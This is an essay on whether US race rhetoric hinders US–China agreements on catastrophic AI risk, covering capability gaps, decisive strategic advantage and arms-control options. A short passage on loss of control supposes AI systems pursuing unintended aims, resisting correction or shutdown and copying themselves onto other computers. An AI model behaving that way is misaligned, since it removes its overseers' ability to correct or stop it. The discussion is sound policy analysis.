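# Race Framing and the Prospects for US–China Agreements on Catastrophic AI Risk

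## Background: frontier AI, shared dangers and arms control

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each regards the other as its main competitor. Their governments have also begun to discuss how to prevent disasters that AI could cause. American officials often describe AI development as a race that one country will win and the other will lose. Scholars and former officials disagree about whether this race framing hinders agreements with China on catastrophic AI risk, the risk of mass harm from AI through misuse, loss of control or war.

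### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The leading American examples are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models; a leading Chinese one is Moonshot's Kimi. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and work through a long task on a computer with little supervision. The frontier moves every few months, so regulators look for a fixed way to identify these systems, and several have chosen the amount of computation used in training. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva institute for security policy, describes a rough consensus around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. South Korean rules use the lower figure as a reference point, a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near it, and an American draft bill of June 2026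 would set a comparable threshold. The threshold needs regular review because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Frontier AI models all learn through deep learning, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits a very large body of data. Compute matters because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, developers have for at least a decade been able to turn more data and computing power into steadily better performance. Spending on compute differs greatly between US and Chinese companies. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at more than ten times that of the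 Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Governments can also withhold compute. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power. Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. One of the newspaper's sources attributed part of the delay to American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a more capable model's answers.

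Expectations about future AI systems influence policy as much as present systems do. Rendall and colleagues distinguish artificial general intelligence, which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, from superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. The step from the first to the second could be short if AI systems took over designing better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement, production and adoption, which takes time. US officials have recently used "superintelligence" more loosely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence",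 so the official term covers systems that people already use.

### The distance between the two countries

On the composite test that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model, though Moonshot had yet to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), so the 12-point difference is a fair stand-in for the distance between the countries. But on the company's previous mix of tests, the difference was only 3 points. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train on, make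 up 60 percent of the new score.

Epoch AI finds that American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to early 2026, and that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, averaging seven. In April 2026 the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June, in a public ranking of text models. The headline overstated China's progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing bodies, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. On Epoch AI's index, which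 combines more than 50 benchmarks, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163. Eight points on that index have lately corresponded to about four months, so a five-point gap would be two or three months. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, which cannot be converted into time without knowing the scale. The American lead in late 2026 is therefore probably a matter of months, and wider on difficult private tests than on popular rankings.

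What would happen under an agreement depends on more than how far China now trails the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capability, which rests on its own chips, talent and data, from capability it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the derived part is large, a slowdown by American companies would also slow their Chinese followers, but if it is small, China could catch up during the slowdown. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the answer, holds that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but stay close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American advocacy group SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations of some 44.8 million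 exchanges with Claude by four Chinese firms, but concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm. The GCSP commentary lists attacks on critical infrastructure and help with designing a new pathogen among the risks that both American and Chinese policymakers recognise. Neither harm depends on where the model came from, since a terrorist in one country can use a model from another and a pathogen spreads regardless of who designed it.

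Open-weight models make this problem harder to contain at home. Once users have downloaded a model, they can modify it and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar lag for hacking ability, with recent open models performing like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that lag was six to ten months, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had discovered previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and withheld it from the public. If the British estimate holds, such a decision by one company gives defenders perhaps half a year before open models have similar hacking ability.

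Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. The argument that this could be catastrophic has three premises: developers will build systems much more capable than people, some will pursue aims their developers did not intend, and people will then be unable to correct them or switch them off. If all three hold, the developer's nationality offers no protection, since a system able to copy itself could spread to computers anywhere. The disputed premises are the second and third. The GCSP commentary calls loss of control the most debated of the shared risks and the hardest to define, though it still appears in national threat assessments.

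War between the powers is a different sort of danger because it arises from their relations with each other. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could cause such a war. Automated forces leave commanders less time to decide in a crisis, and some states might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. States cannot count AI as they count missiles and aircraft, so two governments might each go to war expecting to win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI would soon locate its submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this last scenario, arguing that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire.

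### Arms control between rivals

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave a standard Cold War formulation of the idea that enemies might cooperate against such dangers. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they wrote that a country's military relation with potential enemies involves "strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict. They named three such interests: avoiding a war neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes. They used "arms control" to mean any cooperation between potential enemies that serves these ends.

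Rival states can benefit from arms control without being friends. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have nothing to agree on. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, starts from the observation that military preparations and even war are not zero-sum. Two nuclear powers may disagree about every other outcome and still both rank an accidental nuclear exchange last. A measure that makes such an exchange less likely benefits both, whoever is ahead, and need not reduce the number of weapons on either side.

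Both governments now speak about AI in a way that fits this description. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two positions are compatible as long as the safety measure does little to weaken either country's competitive position. A promise to keep humans in command of weapons leaves both countries free to build the strongest models they can, whereas a ceiling on the strength of those models would not.

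### What an agreement could ask for

Proposals for US–China agreements on AI therefore differ in what a state would give up and in how much it would have to reveal.

| Kind of agreement | What each state gives up | What each state reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable limit: a cap on an activity whose breach the other side can detect in time to respond | Freedom to go beyond the cap, for instance to train a model with more than a set amount of compute | Enough about its chips and data centres for the other side to check |
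| Shared red line: an act or capability that the parties agree never to allow | One specific option, such as letting AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Little or nothing, unless the parties add checks |
| Testing agreement: an arrangement to share methods or results of safety tests, or to test models jointly | No capability, though tests may delay a release | Methods or results; for joint tests, possibly access to the model |

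All three have had advocates in 2026. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo favours red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims too ambitious for the next phase of talks. They recommend that technical experts exchange testing methods and safeguards, without either government making its conduct depend on the other's. They contrast this with "arms control", by which they mean a negotiated bargain over limits. Schelling and Halperin's wider definition would include an exchange of test methods that lowered the danger of war.

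Governments can agree to a red line while giving up almost nothing. In 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In MacCarthy and Schonander's reading, each government already thought this wise for its own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A cap on training compute would be much harder to agree on, since it would bind a government just when it most wanted to exceed the cap, and would require it to let a rival verify compliance.

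The question is whether treating frontier AI as an asset that would give its owner lasting dominance makes agreement with Beijing harder, and for which kinds of agreement. McGuire, who wants the United States to keep the largest lead it can, says that even tighter export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Rendall and colleagues believe that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to win could provoke it to do so.

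In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported. They added the understanding about military decisions when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at that meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The two expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

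## What it means to call frontier AI a decisive strategic asset

The usual definition of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is a level of technology and other strengths "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Only the stricter definition requires the advantage to last. If a state could conquer its rivals this month but does nothing and they catch up next year, it had the advantage under Bostrom's wording but not under the stricter definition. The stricter definition, a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to dominate all rivals,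 is more useful for policy.

Both versions depend on what everyone else has, so no AI system is decisive in itself, however capable. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

Most technological leads bring sales, better intelligence and somewhat better weapons, but rivals can still refuse the leader's demands. The value of a general-purpose technology such as electricity comes from spreading it through an economy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if AI resembles electricity, a state might gain more from using it widely than from developing it first, and other states could keep rough military parity by doing the same. A deterrent weapon protects its owner without giving it command over other states. North Korea has about 7 percent of the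 population of the United States, and its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, but they do not let it dominate other countries.

The definition also requires a single holder. AI could outperform all of humanity and still give no one a decisive advantage if its many copies worked for different owners, as the researcher Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject. Several competing companies own the leading American models, so their lead does not automatically belong to the US government.

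The claim that frontier AI is a decisive asset rests on four premises:

1. AI progress will be fast enough to open a large lead.
2. The lead will last.
3. Its holder can turn it into military or political dominance, even over a nuclear power.
4. The rival cannot steal, copy or sabotage the leading AI in time.

The claim requires all four, but they are not independent. AI that rapidly improved itself would make a large lead, a lasting lead and military dominance all more likely.

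### Can progress open a large lead?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* how a large lead might open. In their scenario, a developer builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if bottlenecks held the overall gain to a factor of ten, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extends the argument to weapons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq,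 and it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. The comparison is consistent with his projected speedup, since two or three years at ten times the normal pace would produce 20 or 30 years of progress.

The best objection is that if AI progress is continuous and rivals stay close behind, no state will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it does not follow that it could dominate one at level 29. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. New technologies usually diffuse, he argued, and a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. His argument is strong for a lone company but much weaker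 for a superpower, which starts with a large share of world output and has one main rival to outdo.

Some writers think gradual AI progress would be enough to produce a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, using "soft takeoff" to mean roughly an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called one of the original piece's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered a repaired version.

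Measurements of recent progress partly support both sides. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. The pace therefore more than doubled, but it then held steady. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 at the start of that period, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 163 by July 2026, which is still about 14 points a year. The latest stretch looks steeper. GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025, so the frontier gained some 11 points in seven months, a rate nearer 19 a year. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI coding agents to build new AI is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. The index shows nothing like a tenfold acceleration up to July, but those scores predate the autumn's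 models and do not measure military value.

### How long would a lead last?

Historically, leading technology projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, according to Grace's summary of Bostrom. Bostrom expects a larger lead in AI because a self-improving system might accelerate. A project that started its own take-off only slightly later could still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues believe a first mover's advantage might persist for years or even indefinitely. Having far more chips could reinforce that advantage by letting the leader run far more copies of its AI. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and is forecast to be 2.2 percent in 2027.

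The same paper gives reasons to doubt that this would last. Export controls have had limited long-run success in stopping the spread of technology, and the paper finds little evidence that a performance gap in chips would persist for long. Followers also have a cost advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it.

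So far the record favours the sceptics. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, which is short by the standards of military technology. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7 percent in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, 2026). Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot, published in July, according to the commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Moonshot chose which results to publish, so that count probably overstates Kimi's performance. But none of these figures shows the steadily widening gap that a compounding lead would produce.

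A lag measured in months can mislead, however, when the pace of progress changes. A seven-month lag equals about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index if the frontier gains 6 points a year, and about 8 points if it gains 14, so a follower that stays seven months behind falls further behind in capability when progress speeds up. Followers also learn partly by copying the leader, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that catching up could therefore take longer than the lag even if the leader stopped. There is good evidence that leads have been short under present conditions, but that is a weak test of the argument for a lasting lead, which is a forecast about conditions in which AI does most of the research.

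### Dominance over a nuclear power

A state does not dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities. So Katzke and Futerman count a military advantage as decisive only if it can defeat nuclear deterrents. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be able to do this. In his view, it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotage nuclear forces with swarms of mouse-sized drones, and run robot factories that built thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

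An OpenAI paper on international security illustrates the danger to submarines with a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. In this scenario, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, detection would already be fifty years beyond the level the fleet's planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

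In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon bases his objection on how nuclear weapons changed war. Before 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. In a nuclear crisis, how much each side cares about the stakes matters more than economic size or better weapons.

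AI could overcome nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden weapons stores almost simultaneously. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. A plan with 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, each with a 99.9 percent chance, would work about 37 percent of the time. Backups would improve a real plan's odds, but Fearon's deeper point is that no one, including a superintelligence, would have the test data to know what those odds are.

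The defender can also make the attacker's task harder at modest cost by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, moving missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal, or hiding bombs near the attacker's cities in advance. Near-perfect missile defence would encourage such alternatives.

This is the most serious difficulty for the decisive view, because a government considering a first strike needs to be nearly certain of success, while its opponent needs only a few surviving weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas guessing how people could defeat them. If so, the attacker's own leaders would also struggle to judge whether the plan would work. Fearon concedes that countermeasures take time and that an AI able to control minds on a large scale would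 defeat them, though he considers that possibility fanciful.

Slower routes to dominance face other obstacles. Aschenbrenner expects the leaders' economies to grow by tens of percent a year and to dwarf everyone else's within a decade at most. That wealth would buy large conventional forces and influence over third countries. But Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, judge from earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance.

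For AI to give a state a decisive advantage, the state must also keep control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the rapid self-improvement most likely to produce a large lead is also most likely to end in loss of control, in which case no state holds the advantage.

### Theft, copying and sabotage

Aschenbrenner's case for a secure American lead depends on AI companies protecting their work. He thought their better algorithms might soon give them as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but in 2024 he considered their security so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms. China could also steal the weights of a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion. So the best-known advocate of the decisive view believed that one of its premises, a secure lead, was false when he wrote, and he urged the companies to lock down their laboratories.

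Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this is possible soon. They cite a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to bring them to four or five. Distillation does not even require a break-in. They concede that nobody yet knows whether AI will eventually help defenders more than thieves.

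Stealing a model provides only part of a lead, though, because the thief still needs skilled engineers to improve it and chips to run it. With far fewer chips, China could match the quality of American AI for a while but still run fewer copies.

Sabotage would be a cruder way to close the gap, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of it to deter any open bid for monopoly. Physical attacks would be hard to keep limited. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, observes that crippling the large American AI industry would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, and that no state could bomb it anonymously. Covert cyberattacks are easier to deny but may do less damage.

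### Two hard cases

If the United States reached some important level of AI six months before China, and China then caught up, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than normal during those six months to match the 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War comparison. The United States would also have to build and field the results in that time. Aschenbrenner says that "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but he relies on weapons that need little manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces.

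If the United States does nothing irreversible before China catches up, its lead was useful but not decisive in the stricter sense. The lead could still be decisive under Bostrom's wording, because Washington may have been able to dominate for those six months and chosen not to. The same question arises about the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader thought the United States could have used the monopoly to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed after losing a few cities.

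Suppose American AI can break into almost any Chinese network but cannot find China's submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance". A strategic advantage is decisive only if it is what they call a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will.

Fearon accepts that subnuclear dominance, such as a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications and targeting, could still greatly strengthen conventional operations, "at least in the short run". It might decide a battle around Taiwan, but it would not let the United States occupy China or dictate to it, because China's leaders could respond to a threat to their survival by raising the risk of nuclear war. Cutting the submarines' communications would help only temporarily unless the attacker destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government before the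 links were restored.

### Acting on the belief

Governments act on what they expect AI to do, and they may be wrong. In Mueller's analysis, leaders' beliefs about how close a rival is to advanced AI, and what it would gain, matter more for stability than the facts. Russia, for example, responded to American missile defence without facing a working shield. Fearon notes that Russian worries about those defences, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting them, appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defence cannot stop.

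Falling behind matters more to a state that believes AI is decisive. If AI is only a useful technology, a state that falls six months behind loses some sales and some military edge and can catch up later, but if AI is decisive, the same delay might end its independence. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that adversaries who saw AI this way could consider even a risk of nuclear war worth taking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the belief can also spread, if one state's racing convinces its opponent that racing is the only protection.

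Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war but also less likely to guard against loss of control. Even if Washington wanted only a useful lead, Beijing might believe it was seeking a decisive one. Beijing would then have reason to hide more missiles, step up espionage and distrust an American offer to slow down.

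## The race framing: who uses it and what it does

Beijing has to judge what Washington wants from AI partly by what American leaders say, which may not match what either country is doing. The two countries are in a race if each speeds up its work on frontier AI to beat the other. A leader who believes in a race is convinced that the rival is doing this, but may be mistaken. Race framing means talking publicly about a race.

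Each of these can exist without the others. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch, so the talk did not produce the belief. The Trump administration talks constantly of a race but has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

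Whether the US and China are actually racing or only believe they are matters for diplomacy, because better information could correct a mistaken belief, but a real race would continue until both sides had reason to stop. Talk of a race matters mostly because it affects what leaders believe and what they can defend at home.

### Race language in Washington

American worry about losing to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's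 AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips.

Until then, the prize was mostly general industrial and military strength. After the release of ChatGPT that November, some senior officials came to expect that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it first lasting dominance. The congressional US–China Economic and Security Review Commission went furthest. Its 2024 report, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

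Trump's officials kept the word "race", but many of them redefined what winning means. The first line of the July 2025 AI Action Plan describes the country as in a race for "global dominance". Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military race, where winning resembles being first to build nuclear weapons, from an economic race, where winning is closer to securing oil supplies. Only the military race depends on the belief that AI is a decisive asset. A country that wants its companies to sell the most chips and software can agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions without giving up any sales.

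Trump's statements grew more frequent in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) adds that Trump thought winning would itself help address the risks.

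At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Four days later he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On 29 September he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位* (2026), paraphrased him as saying that day that AI would have only winners and losers.

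"Whoever wins AI, wins" sounds like the decisive view, but on 29 September Trump gave a commercial reason for not wanting to govern AI jointly with Xi. According to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story, he said joint governance would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. It is therefore hard to tell whether Trump believes in a decisive prize or simply wants American companies to stay ahead. Either way, he was unusually opposed to restraint. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

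### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The best-known denial is *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper by the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the story dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling.

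Chinese policy documents support this reading. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that true AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

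Spending is further evidence of this. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised, including its stock market flotation, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Transformer considers pooling the country's computing power in one programme necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI, and Beijing had not done so.

Some evidence, however, suggests that China is competing to build advanced AI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself and surpassing people. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. Xi has called on China to win advantages in AI, and the country is building its own chip industry. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) rated Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to leading American products and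 described large computing systems built from it as a homegrown alternative to American platforms.

None of this proves that the state is pursuing superintelligence. A government that wanted AI in every factory would also want its own chips, especially after Washington had cut off the best foreign ones, and Xi's call fits both a race for markets and a race for dominance. Alibaba's roadmap is much more explicit, but it is a company's plan, and Alibaba has reason to talk up the need for the computing services it sells.

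The sceptics' evidence has weaknesses too. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. China's lack of a national programme is weak evidence, since the United States has reached the frontier through competing private companies without one. China's modest spending may also reflect what it can afford. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would not make sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If these limits explain the modest spending, Chinese laboratories could change their strategy if they had more chips.

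On the public record, Chinese companies are competing at the frontier of AI, and some want superintelligence. Their government wants to be strong and self-sufficient in AI, but there is little sign that it is pursuing superintelligence as a way to settle its rivalry with the United States. A secret programme would not appear in published plans, but Rendall and colleagues note that neither country yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

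### Calling restraint surrender

Race framing could hinder an agreement by making restraint look like defeat. This effect has the most evidence, because companies and politicians have openly argued that restraint means losing. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

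Companies have spent heavily to spread this message. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's "competitive edge". In its comments on the Action Plan that year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. That August OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

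The spending shows that companies find the argument useful, but not that it decides votes. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, but the ban did not become law.

Commercial interest does not explain everything either. Amodei had argued for years that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, yet he called for a slowdown. Altman, whose company had warned in 2025 of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", supported him. Sacks, by then co-chair of a presidential advisory council, told them to "go ahead" and suggested that they feared liability for damage their products caused. Other industry leaders remained close to the president. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names Sacks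 and Jensen Huang as advisers to Trump, who has urged unfettered development to outpace China. Huang heads Nvidia, which has a direct interest in demand for chips.

Nearly all of this lobbying concerned domestic rules rather than a treaty. Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", apparently meaning "overtake". This is an objection to the United States stopping alone. It would lose most of its force if China accepted the same limit and the United States could verify China's compliance. Someone who sincerely believes the United States is in a race with China might therefore reject a national pause but accept a joint one.

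Opponents have also attacked joint action. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at the Capitol in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Trump likewise objected to governing AI jointly with Xi. A senator who favoured a limit on both countries would have to explain why it was not a concession. An exchange of test methods would be easier to defend because it would not affect the US lead.

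### Reading offers as tricks

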